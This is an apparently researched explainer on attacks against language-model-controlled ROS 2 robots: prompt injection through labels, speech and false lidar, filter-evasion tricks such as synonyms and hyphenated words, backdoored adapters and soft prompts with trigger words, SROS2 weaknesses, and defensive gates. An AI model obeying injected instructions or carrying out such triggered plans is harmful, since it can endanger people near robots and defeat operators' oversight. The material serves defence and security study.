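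A hidden instruction can also spread between robots. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked a simulated household in which one model, GPT-4o-mini, controls several robots. They put hostile text either in the task description or among one robot's observations. Some of the hostile instructions were to break a mug and an egg, which could make a real task such as putting the mug in the fridge impossible. Others were four-step sequences that ended with a knife in a microwave.

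The model received all the robots' observations in a single prompt, so text planted in one robot's observations could affect what the others did. Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the attackers' success but didn't eliminate it. The researchers ran each attack condition only five times. They added the hostile text directly to the observations without using a camera, so they describe their success rates as an upper bound.

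### RIPA's simulated ROS 2 robot

The most detailed experiment on ROS 2 itself is *RIPA*, by Nima Dorzhiev of Pennsylvania State University. *RIPA* uses a simulated TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot, in Gazebo with ROS 2 Jazzy. Software reads the text on an object and sends it to a language model. The model returns one of a few fixed labels, such as those for zone A and zone B, and a program converts the label into velocities on /cmd_vel.

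Each attack text contains an order to go to zone A and the attacker's order to go to zone B, and the attack succeeds if the robot sets off for zone B. Dorzhiev presented the attacker's order in three ways: as an open instruction to ignore what came before, as a fake system message on a new line, and between markers that imitate the model's internal prompt format. He ran every combination of model and attack 100 times.

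| Model | Open override | Fake system message | Fake format markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the smaller models never followed the open override but always followed the two disguised versions. Dorzhiev suggests, but did not test, that their training taught them to distrust certain phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions, but not orders from the wrong source. The largest Llama model and the tiny Gemma model were equally vulnerable, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Size could still matter, because the models also differ in maker and training.

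DeepSeek's 61% understates the attack's success rate because Dorzhiev counted 15 of the 100 runs as failures when the model's service took longer than eight seconds to answer. Among the 85 runs with an answer, the attack succeeded in 61, or 72%. An earlier batch of five runs had a 100% success rate, which shows that small samples can mislead. The other figures are less informative than a hundred runs might suggest. Dorzhiev set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so repeating the same text mostly produces the same result.

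A larger limitation is that the robot normally takes its order from the label on the object, so anyone who can replace the label could just write zone B on it. The table therefore shows what a model does when one message contains two conflicting orders, not how often text in the surroundings overrides a separate order from the operator. In the fruit-sorting experiment, the operator's order and the note were separate, which is probably one reason its success rates were so much lower.

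The fixed list of answers limited the damage. The attacker could choose the wrong zone but could not invent a speed or call another function.

### Speech and false laser readings

To test the audio channel, Dorzhiev generated spoken versions of the attacks, transcribed them with the speech-recognition model Whisper, and gave each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The open override and the fake system message each succeeded in all 30 runs. The fake format markers succeeded in 29, and the remaining run timed out.

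Whisper garbled the format markers beyond recognition, with a word error rate of 92%, but the attack still succeeded more often than with the intact text, which worked in 61 of 100 runs. Perhaps the model was more likely to reject the markers than the order inside them. The experiment used clean synthetic speech from a file, which Whisper transcribed only once. Speech shouted across a noisy warehouse would be a harder test.

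The third channel was the robot's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all around the robot. A program divides the 360 readings into eight directions and describes each direction in words, for example as clear or close. This description goes into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that holds the model's standing instructions. The attacker uses another program on the network to publish false scans ten times a second.

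DeepSeek-V4-Flash responded in the same way in all 30 runs of each version:

| False scan | Model's response |
|---|---|
| Obstacle 0.3 m ahead, clear elsewhere | Turn left |
| Obstacles 0.3 m away in every direction | Stop |
| Clear ahead, obstacles in the other seven directions | Stop |

These results count as a 100% attack success rate, but an attacker with this much access doesn't need to fool the model. Dorzhiev points out that anyone who can publish to the scan topic on an unsecured ROS 2 network can also publish to /cmd_vel and drive the robot directly. He argues that false scans are still worth studying because they are harder to notice. The model issues the command itself, and the logs show a turn to avoid an obstacle. A monitor that only checks whether the model approved a command would let this one through.

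Turning or stopping is also partly the right response, since the robot should avoid an obstacle 30 cm away if the scan is genuine. The 100% figure shows that the model relied completely on the sensor data. Only the response to the scan with a clear path ahead suggests poor judgement, and even there, stopping is not reckless when the robot appears almost surrounded.

The more dangerous attack would hide a real obstacle. In the baseline condition, a scan showing 3.5 m of clear space in every direction made the model drive forward. It would presumably do the same if an attacker published that scan while the robot was facing a wall, but Dorzhiev didn't test this. He also ran the experiment without live readings from the simulated scanner, so no real data contradicted the false scans.

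An attacker can stop a robot with sound, without access to the network. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) disrupted robots by adding false warnings a few words long to the robots' audio.

### A filter for hostile text

Dorzhiev also built a filter that inspects text before it reaches the robot's model. Rules first check for suspicious words and structures. The filter immediately blocks any message that mentions both zones and sends other suspicious messages to a second language model, which decides whether they are malicious. If an error occurs during the check, the message stays blocked.

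Without the filter, the attacks in the first table succeeded in 83.5% of runs on average. With it, none of the known attack patterns succeeded, and the filter didn't block any of 20 harmless commands.

Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised attacks and tried each 30 times. In 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), the attack got past the filter and sent the robot to the wrong zone. All 58 came from two of the attacks. One used synonyms missing from the filter's word list and succeeded all 30 times. The other broke up the words with hyphens and succeeded 28 times. Three more attacks got past the filter, but the robot's model didn't follow them.

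The 10.2% depends on the mix of attacks that Dorzhiev wrote. An attacker who found the synonym attack would use it every time. The judging model couldn't have helped, because the rules classified every successful attack as clean and never passed it on. The synonym attack was also little more than an ordinary order to go to zone B, which this robot is supposed to obey, so no filter can reliably recognise it as an attack without knowing who sent it.

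The rule against naming both zones blocked nine of the 14 disguised attacks that the filter caught. It would also block an honest request to carry a box from zone A to zone B. The filter raised no false alarms on the 20 harmless commands, but each of them named a single zone, so the test did not cover such requests. The filter also does not inspect the lidar description, which enters through the system prompt.

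### Models with hidden triggers

An input filter offers little protection against a backdoor like the one Xie and Wei-Kocsis planted. Developers often adapt an open model with a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that anyone can share online. In the experiment, the attacker trains and publishes an adapter that contains a backdoor, and a robot developer installs it without knowing about the backdoor.

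Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ROS 2's simple Turtlesim simulator and a small Yahboom robot car. The training data had about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the trigger was an everyday phrase for the vehicle, and the answer was always a left turn. An attack succeeded if the operator asked for something other than a left turn, used the trigger phrase, and the robot turned left.

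The researchers poisoned the models in two ways, with very different results. In the first, the model learned to write the wrong instruction in words when the input contained a trigger. This worked, but motor controllers don't read that text. The ROS 2 program then asked the model for a JSON command, and the model usually returned the one the operator had asked for.

In the second, the model learned to produce the wrong JSON directly. When the trigger appeared, it wrote a valid command for a 90-degree left turn, and the wheels turned. The attack succeeded in an average of about 83% of triggered requests across the models. The models still handled over 93% of clean requests correctly and responded in under a second, so a developer who tested the robot without the trigger phrase would probably not notice the attack.

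However, a developer can't rely on a reasoning step to neutralize a backdoor. Another attacker could poison the JSON instead, or a different program might keep the model's written reasoning in the next prompt, giving that reasoning more influence over the command.

As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had a second language model check whether the proposed JSON matched the operator's request. This reduced the attack success rate from 83% to about 20%, and clean requests performed about as well as before. The time from request to movement rose from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. The robot is standing still while it waits for its first command, so the delay is often only annoying, but a spoken request to stop would be delayed too if it took the same route.

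The remaining 20% is rather high for such an easy test. The backdoor made the robot turn left when the operator had asked for something else, which is a very obvious mismatch. A command to drive forward slightly too fast would be harder to catch. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or separate the results on the real car from those in the simulator, so it's unclear how much of the 83% comes from physical movement.

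### The MuTRAP attack on a household robot

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026) attacked a planner that turns a household request into a list of steps. The main language model stays on a central server, where the attacker can't change it. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a short sequence of trained numbers that adapts the model to that robot's job. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies poisoned data to whoever trains it.

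For the attack to work, someone must also include a trigger word in a request once the robot is in use. Al Nahian and colleagues used an optimisation method to choose made-up words that people are unlikely to say by accident. A single soft prompt can hold many triggers. In a test with 20, the least reliable trigger set off the attack 98.1% of the time, and other words set it off 1.6% of the time. With triggers chosen by older methods, those figures were 84.7% and 40.3%.

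Researchers tested two triggers on each of seven open models, from GPT2-Large to models with 8 billion parameters. Attack success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced harmful steps, and their accuracy on clean requests was between 99.4% and 100%. The poisoned planners completed ordinary tasks in a household simulator about as often as clean ones.

The success rate gives partial credit for each harmful step:

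success rate = harmful steps produced / (steps in the harmful plan × number of tests)

The target plan in the main test has three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two steps scores two thirds, although it would injure nobody. This partial credit hardly changes the conclusion, because even at the lowest rate, 97.3%, only 2.7% of the steps were missing. If every missing step came from a different plan, about 8% of the plans would be incomplete (3 × 2.7%), so at least about 92% included all three steps.

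These plans are text, like the poisoned instructions that failed to reach the wheels in the experiment by Xie and Wei-Kocsis. But here the robot's software executes the plan directly, without asking the model to rewrite it as JSON. The two results are consistent because the systems pass different pieces of output to the next program. A developer checking a fine-tuned model should test the output that the next program uses, not just the explanation that comes with it.

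The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, an industrial UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base. The robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and moved to cut a model hand. The paper gives no success rate for this hardware demonstration. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one malicious run on the real robot and one normal run.

In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says many robotics companies may use a model someone else has trained. The attack is therefore most relevant to a company that buys or downloads its fine-tuning from a source it can't check. The same team developed *PROTEA* (2026), which uses a language model to check each step of a plan before the robot carries out that step.

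### Current models and robots in use

The table compares what the main experiments actually tested.

| Study | What moved | What the attacker needed | Trials | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* | Real wheeled robot and robot dog; the driving model only wrote plans | Between voice access and full access | 35 per system | 100% |
| *BadRobot* | Two real arms | Speech | 35 per attack | About 69% |
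| Samarakoon and colleagues | Nothing; photographs only | A printed note | 5,670 in total | 5% to 29%, by model |
| *RIPA*, text | Simulated wheeled robot | Control of a label | 100 per model and attack | 0% to 100% |
| *RIPA*, lidar | Simulated wheeled robot | Access to the ROS 2 network | 30 per false scan | 100% |
| Xie and Wei-Kocsis | Simulated turtle and real car | A poisoned adapter and a trigger phrase | Not given | About 83% |
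| Al Nahian and colleagues | Nothing in the measured tests; a real arm in a demonstration | A poisoned soft prompt and a trigger word | Full test set for each trigger | 97% to 100% |

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Most used models from 2024 and 2025 or small open ones, so their percentages aren't estimates for a robot with a current frontier model. Newer models may well resist crude attacks better. GPT-4o resisted the tricks in *BadRobot* better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, and Qwen3-VL followed few of the printed notes. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model in *RIPA*, followed the open override in 99 of 100 runs.

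The backdoor results depend less on the original model's capability, because the attacker changes its behaviour through extra training. Al Nahian and colleagues could not test proprietary models because they lacked access to them. Small open models are also still relevant to robots because they are fast.

The effect of these attacks on robots in everyday use is less clear. The attack on the Go2 is the strongest evidence here that the problem extends beyond purpose-built test systems, because the Go2 is a commercial product and the attack needed only speech. The other robots were research platforms or simulations. RIPA and the backdoor experiment also used a very direct path from the model to the wheels. On a robot with a speed limit and a laser scanner that stops it near people, an attack could succeed by the study's definition without hurting anyone.

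None of these studies reports an injury or an attack on a robot in normal use. Popular Science's description of the MuTRAP robot attacking a hand refers to the plastic hand in the laboratory. The researchers tested whether an attack could work and did not collect incident reports, so the experiments can't show how often real attacks happen.

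## What does ROS 2's own security prevent?

The false laser readings in *RIPA* worked because any program on the network could publish them. Dorzhiev says this open setup is the common one in practice and calls authenticated DDS a straightforward remedy. ROS 2 includes it in an optional set of features and tools called Secure ROS 2, or SROS2, which controls which programs can join the robot's network and which topics, services and actions each can use. SROS2 does not evaluate what a permitted program sends, so an agent with permission to choose a destination can still choose a bad one.

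### Certificates, permissions and encryption

SROS2 is built on DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that ROS 2 uses three of the extension's five parts: authentication, access control and cryptography. ROS 2 leaves out logging and data tagging because the standard doesn't require them and some DDS products lack them. Without logging, SROS2 keeps no record of who sent what.

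To set up authentication, the robot's owner creates a certificate authority (CA), which in practice is a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner uses the CA's private key to sign a certificate for each program. When two programs discover each other on the network, each checks the other's certificate against its own copy of the CA's public certificate.

Access control needs two more signed files. The governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to encrypt messages and how to treat programs without certificates. The permissions file lists what one program may do. An exercise in ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* shows that adding one space to a signed permissions file invalidates the signature. The program then fails to start if the owner has made security mandatory.

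Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), it also stops them from recording a message and sending it again later.

Each program reads the six security files it needs, including its certificate and private key, from a folder called an enclave. Nodes that run in the same process share an enclave. White and Arguedas (2020) point out in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* that these nodes also share memory, so code in one can use permissions meant for another. If a developer loads the language-model agent and the safety monitor into one process to improve performance, the agent gets the monitor's permissions.

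A program without credentials can do very little. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) put a second vehicle on the same network as a secured robot car. The second vehicle could not see any of the protected topics, though it could still have listened to the encrypted traffic. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the timing and length of encrypted packets can reveal which robots are receiving the same message.

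### Turning it on

According to the current ROS 2 documentation, security is off by default, even when all the security files are in place. The owner turns it on by setting the environment variable ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE to true. The owner should also set ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY to Enforce, because otherwise a node that can't find its security files starts anyway, without security.

Secured nodes don't communicate with unsecured ones, so a single misconfigured node usually looks like a broken component. If the security setting is missing on every node, the mistake is much harder to notice because the nodes communicate normally and the robot works. Anyone on the robot's network can then drive it.

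Certificates alone don't restrict a node to particular topics. ROS 2's tutorial *Setting access controls* adds that restriction in a separate step, which lists the permitted topics and denies everything else by default. In its example, a node allowed to publish on a topic called chatter fails to start if someone redirects its messages to another topic.

ROS 2's *Deployment Guidelines* recommend one enclave per application, with read-only files. The certificate authority's private key should stay with the organisation and off the robot, which doesn't need it to run. Anyone who has that key can add programs to the network and rewrite their permissions. Owners can also store the enclaves' private keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to protect keys.

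All secured nodes should use the same DDS implementation, because ROS 2's *Setting up security* warns that secure communication between different vendors' implementations is not supported. Zenoh, the non-DDS option, needs a separate tool to convert SROS2 policies into Zenoh settings.

Security also slows communication. Sakib and colleagues cite studies in which developers often turned it off because it added delay and lowered throughput. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* warns that the overhead per message matters most for control topics that run at 100 to 1,000 messages per second. At 1,000 per second, each message has only one millisecond, compared with 100 milliseconds for the velocity commands in the earlier one-metre example, which went out ten times a second. The delay depends on the computer, the message size and the DDS implementation, so developers need to measure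 it on their own robot.

### Permissions for an agent that only chooses destinations

An example is a wheeled robot with a laser scanner, a camera and a language-model agent. The agent sends destinations to Nav2, which plans a route and publishes velocities on /cmd_vel. A safety monitor reads those velocities, compares them with the laser scan and publishes the ones it accepts on /cmd_vel_safe. The base controller takes commands only from /cmd_vel_safe.

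| Program | May publish | May read | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner driver | /scan | Nothing | None |
| Camera driver | /image | Nothing | None |
| Language-model agent | Nothing | /scan, /image | May call navigate_to_pose |
| Nav2 | /cmd_vel | /scan, /odom | May execute navigate_to_pose |
| Safety monitor | /cmd_vel_safe | /cmd_vel, /scan | None |
| Base controller | /odom | /cmd_vel_safe | None |

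The /odom topic carries the controller's estimate of how far the robot has moved. The table leaves out the map and the topics every node needs for discovery and its own parameters.

White and Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, define the format in which an owner writes these rules. The agent's row becomes:

```
<profile ns="/" node="agent">
  <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
    <topic>scan</topic>
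    <topic>image</topic>
  </topics>
  <actions call="ALLOW">
    <action>navigate_to_pose</action>
  </actions>
</profile>
```

Anything the policy doesn't allow is forbidden, and an explicit DENY overrides an ALLOW. The SROS2 tools convert the policy into a DDS permissions file, which the owner then signs.

The format accepts wildcards, but White and Fazzari suggest discouraging them. On this robot, a rule that let Nav2 publish to cmd_vel* would also let it publish to /cmd_vel_safe and bypass the monitor.

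Many robots use a shared topic called /tf to tell all their programs where the parts of the robot are, and several nodes publish to it. Xia, Gao and Shi used false messages on /tf to shift a simulated self-driving car's estimate of its own position (*Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, 2025). A subscriber can't tell which permitted node sent a message, so the language-model agent should not have permission to publish to /tf.

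### What the permissions stop

| Attempt | Does SROS2 stop it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger's laptop publishes to /cmd_vel_safe or /scan | Yes, because the laptop has no certificate |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent publish a velocity | Yes, because the agent can't publish velocities |
| The agent tries to change the wheel radius | Yes, because it can't call the controller's parameter services |
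| The agent sends the robot to a restricted room | No, because the agent may send goals |
| Someone holds a board in front of the laser scanner | No, because the driver is allowed to publish what it measures |
| An attacker takes over the laser scanner's driver | No, because the driver is allowed to publish to /scan |

The restricted room is the most important case for a language-model agent. Suppose text on a sign causes the agent to send the robot to map position (12, 3), inside a room it should never enter. The agent has a valid certificate and permission to call navigate_to_pose, so ROS 2's security allows the goal. The monitor detects only ordinary speeds and clear space ahead, so it doesn't intervene either.

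SROS2 can't filter goals by their contents, because its permissions cover the names of topics, services and actions, not the values inside messages. An owner can't write a rule that allows only destinations in the warehouse, or one that stops a sender from setting a single field of the goal, such as the behaviour tree that changes how Nav2 drives. Another program has to read the goal and compare it with a map of permitted areas.

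DDS permissions still limit what a hijacked agent can do. It can choose a bad destination, but it can't set its own speed or turn off the monitor through a parameter. The permissions also apply if the agent's code tries to publish directly, unlike a list of allowed tools inside the agent's software.

The board in front of the scanner works because, as *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains, SROS2 protects data once it enters the communication system but doesn't check whether the data matches the physical world.

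### A second path to the same motor

A gate can't stop a command that reaches the motor another way. In *Proposal*, a forum thread about safety checks close to a robot's motors, one commenter writes that "a second door, not a weak door" accounts for most of the real failures they see.

The way to find these doors is to start at the motor and work backwards, listing everything that can change its motion. On the example robot, there are several places to look:

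- **Another topic.** The base controller may still accept commands from an old joystick topic that someone used during testing.
- **A service.** ros2_control has services for switching controllers. A program that can call them may be able to replace the base controller with one that takes wheel speeds from a different topic.
- **A parameter.** Besides the wheel radius, the monitor's own minimum distance needs protection, because changing it could make the monitor ignore a person nearby.
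- **A bridge.** A web page or a ROS 1 program may be able to send messages through a node that has broad permissions.
- **The motor driver itself.** Some drivers accept commands over a serial cable or a network port, where DDS permissions do not apply.

Velocity multiplexers often create an unintended path for velocity commands. The widely used twist_mux takes commands from several topics and forwards those from the active source with the highest priority. A developer might give Nav2 a priority of 10 and the joystick 100, so a person can take over by moving the stick. Control returns to Nav2 if the joystick sends nothing for a set time, such as half a second.

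twist_mux assigns priority by topic and doesn't check who published the message. On an unsecured network, an attacker can publish to the joystick topic and override Nav2. SROS2 permissions can prevent this by allowing only the joystick's node to publish to that topic.

If the multiplexer, twist_mux, comes before the monitor, the monitor checks commands from both the joystick and Nav2. If it comes after the monitor, joystick commands reach the wheels unchecked. Some owners may want that, for example to free a robot whose movement the monitor is blocking, but they need to protect the joystick topic as carefully as /cmd_vel_safe.

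Bridges cause a different problem. DDS treats rosbridge, the node that ROS-MCP-Server connects through, as a single participant, so every web client acts with rosbridge's permissions. If an operator's control panel drives the robot through the same rosbridge node the agent uses, the agent can drive it too. The agent therefore needs its own bridge, with only the permissions in the agent's row of the table. SROS2 doesn't authenticate web clients, so the owner also needs a login or firewall on the web side.

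ros1_bridge, which passes messages between ROS 1 and ROS 2, can undermine SROS2 altogether. Xia and colleagues gave an attacker a ROS 2 node with no permission to use a camera's topics. The node started a ROS 1 program, which needed no permission, and the bridge passed its messages to the protected side. The attacker could flip the camera's image and copy the pictures. A velocity topic on the same kind of bridge would give an attacker a route to the wheels.

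### Published flaws and what happened to them

Deng and colleagues used a mathematical model of ROS 2 to search for flaws in SROS2 and found four. They assumed the attacker already controlled one robot in a fleet and had valid credentials.

Two of the flaws let that robot keep permissions the owner had withdrawn. It could save an old permissions file and reload it, because the signature was still valid. It could also leave its nodes running, since DDS reads the permissions only when a node starts. The other two flaws leaked information. A default setting in Fast DDS signed some protocol data without encrypting it, which revealed which nodes used which topics. Many official example permissions files also contained details about other nodes.

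The researchers tested the first three flaws on real TurtleBot3 robots. The attacker sent false positions for another robot, which made the central planner choose a bad route, and the victim robot crashed into walls and other robots. When the victim's obstacle avoidance was switched on, the robot used its own sensors and stopped instead. This prevented the crash after access control had failed, but the robot could no longer do its job.

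ROS 2's developers acknowledged the flaws and added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but there was no complete automatic fix at the time. In 2025, Xia and colleagues still described only two ways to invalidate an enclave: wait for it to expire, or update the security files on every device and restart the nodes. The certificate in ROS 2's tutorial lasts ten years, so waiting for it to expire is impractical.

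Xia and colleagues also found that SROS2 ties an enclave to a node's name, so a malicious program with a leaked enclave can start a new node under that name and use its permissions. The ROS 2 team acknowledged this problem too. On the example robot, an agent that writes and runs Python could use the monitor's private key to start a node with the monitor's identity and publish to /cmd_vel_safe, so the agent must not be able to read that key. Running the agent in a container that holds only the agent's own enclave would prevent it from reading the key.

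Sakib and colleagues modified the SROS2 tools to send an attacker the keys as the owner created them. The attacker could then join a small robot car's network as a trusted node. In single trials, false throttle commands caused a high-speed crash, and a false distance to a stop sign made the car drive past it. Keeping the CA key off the robot would not have prevented the theft, because it happened during key creation. The researchers recommend verifying software packages before installation and checking whether incoming messages are physically plausible.

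They also cite a flaw in the default certificate setup. When one certificate authority (CA) handles both identity and permissions, a node can sign its own permissions file and have it accepted. ROS 2's tools still create a single CA for both jobs by default. Using two separate CAs, which DDS Security allows, should fix the flaw.

Other attacks target the software that SROS2 depends on. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) attacked the encryption library and the security configuration file, and noted that DDS Security assumes the operating system is secure. *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware* examined six DDS implementations and reported serious flaws in Fast DDS, ROS 2's default, so owners need to update the DDS library as well as ROS 2. But some reported flaws are doubtful. Multiple third parties dispute both the access-control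 flaw in Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450* and the Humble claim described earlier.

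## How can a gate check each command before it is sent?

SROS2 can limit an agent to one topic or action, but it doesn't check the speeds or destinations the agent sends. A pre-execution gate checks them using ordinary code that compares each tool call with fixed rules. To keep the agent from bypassing the gate on the example robot, the owner would move the permission to call navigate_to_pose from the agent to the gate, and the agent would send its requests to the gate.

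The gate checks only the proposed action, not the conversation that led to it. *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a developer forum post by Julio, describes one such gate, xZane, which has run on a ROS 2 robot, a television and a robot vacuum. However an attacker words a request, the model still has to propose an action with specific values, and xZane compares those values with the range that the device's integrator has declared.

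### Six checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. A gate can't compare a speed with a limit until it has confirmed that the speed is a number.

**Schema and type.** A schema lists the fields a tool call must have and the type of each. The gate blocks a call with a missing field, an unexpected field, or a word where a number belongs. This check probably catches more accidental errors than attacks. In the ROSClaw tests, malformed values, such as text in a velocity field, accounted for 38% of Llama 4 Maverick's failures and 8% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

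Many model providers can force a model's output to follow a schema during generation. This saves retries but guarantees very little about the content. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) tests plans for groups of ROS 2 robots. One of its test cases checks that the plan names the required robots and gives the right number of different destinations, so a plan could pass even if it sent every robot to the wrong place.

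**Finite numbers.** A floating-point field can also hold infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which programs use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that blocks speeds above 0.5 lets NaN through, while a rule that allows only speeds of at most 0.5 blocks it. Standard JSON has no NaN, but Python's built-in parser accepts it by default, so the gate should test for it explicitly.

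Unit errors are harder to catch. ROS velocity messages use metres per second and radians per second. If the operator asks for 90 degrees per second and the model writes 90, the command is for about 14 turns per second, which the speed limit will catch. If the operator asks for 1 degree per second and the model writes 1, the robot turns 57 times too fast, but the command may still be within the limit. A check on the number alone can't find this mistake, though putting the unit in the field's name, as in linear_x_m_per_s, makes it less likely.

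Next, the gate checks an **interface allowlist** to see whether the agent may use this tool with this topic, service or action. In ROSClaw, such a list blocked the model's service calls and parameter writes.

The same method works for values. In *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026), which uses ROS 2, the model picks a numbered place from the robot's map, and a number that isn't on the map produces no navigation command. The tool server in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) rejects a call that refers to an object missing from the scene. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), which concerns an assistant in a car, has a stricter rule that the agent can use a destination's identifier only if an earlier tool result contained it. This prevents invented destinations but would not help against a poisoned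 tool result, because the attacker's identifier would then have come from a tool.

The gate has to ignore the sign of the commanded speed when it checks the limit, or −5 m/s will pass as less than 0.5 m/s. It also needs to limit duration, because even at 0.5 m/s, a ten-minute command moves the robot 300 metres.

When a value is too high, the gate can either block the command or lower the value to the limit. Lowering it keeps the robot working but changes the movement. If the model asks for 2 m/s for one second and the gate reduces this to 0.5 m/s, the robot stops after half a metre instead of two, and the model may plan its next step from the wrong position. Blocking the command and returning the reason is usually better, because the model can then propose a command within the limit. The software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) does this for robot arms when none of the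 model's proposed motions is possible.

A gate that checks each command separately can let through a long series of small movements. If each command is limited to 0.5 m/s for three seconds, no single command moves the robot more than 1.5 m, but 20 of them in a minute can move it 30 m. The gate therefore needs to record recent commands and limit the total distance they allow. Sudden changes in velocity matter too, because going from 0.5 m/s forward to 0.5 m/s backward is a change of 1 m/s even though both speeds are allowed. The draft contract in *Proposal* caps acceleration and motor effort as well as speed.

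Retries of blocked commands also need a limit. Cardenas and colleagues found that 19% of failures came from a model resending a blocked command unchanged. The share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4 Maverick. ROSClaw doesn't yet stop these repeats, but its developers plan to cap retries and then trigger a fallback or an emergency stop. Its validator could include other rate limits and preconditions, which they haven't tested.

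A gate can check **state preconditions**, because an otherwise correct command can be wrong while the robot is charging or someone is loading it. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a voice-controlled arm mounted on a wheelchair. Before the arm moves, the software checks that the controller is ready, the target is visible and nobody has interrupted the task. These checks need recent data, so a gate should also block commands when its information about the robot is too old. Even an accurate check holds only for the moment it is made. If someone steps in front of the robot a second later, only a runtime monitor can deal with that.

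The developer also has to decide what happens if the gate fails. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, a check that hits an internal error has no effect, so a faulty check can't block a good command. That may be reasonable for some functions in a car's assistant, but for a robot that moves near people, an error should block the command. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the check by crashing it.

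### Three commands through a simple gate

Here is a small gate for a two-wheeled robot. Each "require" line blocks the command if its condition is false.

```
gate(text, robot, recent):
  call = parse_json(text)
  require fields(call) == {tool, linear_x, angular_z, duration}
  v, w, t = call.linear_x, call.angular_z, call.duration
  require v, w and t are numbers
  require v, w and t are finite
  require call.tool == "drive"
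  require abs(v) <= 0.5 and abs(w) <= 1.0        # m/s, rad/s
  require 0 < t <= 3.0                           # seconds
  require recent.distance + abs(v) * t <= 5.0    # metres per minute
  require robot.ready and robot.data_age <= 0.2  # seconds
  ALLOW

on any error or failed requirement: BLOCK and return the reason
```

Suppose the operator asks the robot to move forward a little, the robot is ready, and it hasn't moved in the last minute. The model might produce any of these commands:

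| linear_x | angular_z | duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fast" | 0.0 | 2.0 | Blocked, because linear_x is not a number |
| 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | Blocked, because 5.0 is above 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | Allowed |

The last command makes the robot reverse 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 m, although the operator asked it to go forward. Every field is valid and the speed is low. The gate has no information about what is behind the robot, which could be empty floor or a flight of stairs. ROSClaw's optional laser guard, which blocks movement near obstacles, covers only forward motion. The backdoor that Xie and Wei-Kocsis planted also relied on commands that were valid but wrong, in this case left turns.

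Lower limits would not fix this. To detect the wrong direction, the gate needs the operator's request in a form it can compare with the command.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be achieved by putting all these rules in the prompt instead. In their simulation, a drone searches for a victim and a small wheeled robot then drives to the position the drone reports. The robots run on ROS 2, and the model GPT-5.4-mini plans the mission.

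Two versions of the system gave the model the same prompt, including the available skills and the rules. In one version, a program also checked each step just before sending it. It checked that the robot had the requested skill, that the arguments were valid, that this step came next in the mission, that the robot was in a suitable state, and that any value produced during the mission was available. The researchers ran 20 missions with each version, eight of which contained a fault, such as an unavailable robot or a destination outside the permitted area.

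With the rules only in the prompt, 23% of steps were false dispatches, meaning the software sent an invalid step to a robot. All eight faults got through, and six moved a robot. In the out-of-bounds missions, the wheeled robot kept heading for an invalid destination until the mission's 300-second time limit. The other two faults caused no movement only because the navigation software rejected the malformed goals. When the program checked each step, it blocked all eight faults and allowed every valid step, so there were no false dispatches.

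The researchers introduced only eight faults, all of kinds the checks covered, and their 95% confidence interval for the share blocked runs from 68% to 100%. Still, both versions used the same prompt, so the improvement came from the enforcement. In a second experiment, with mock interfaces for a humanoid and a robot dog, they sent identical plans through both versions, and the false dispatch rate fell from 9 of 35 steps to zero.

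Two of the failures would get past the simple gate above. In one, the victim's position arrived as NaN, and the model took an approximate position from the surrounding text and sent the wheeled robot there. The model's command contained a finite number, so a test for NaN in the tool call would not have caught the error. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the model write only the word "victim". The checking program reads the coordinates directly from the drone's published result and rejects the step if they are missing or not finite.

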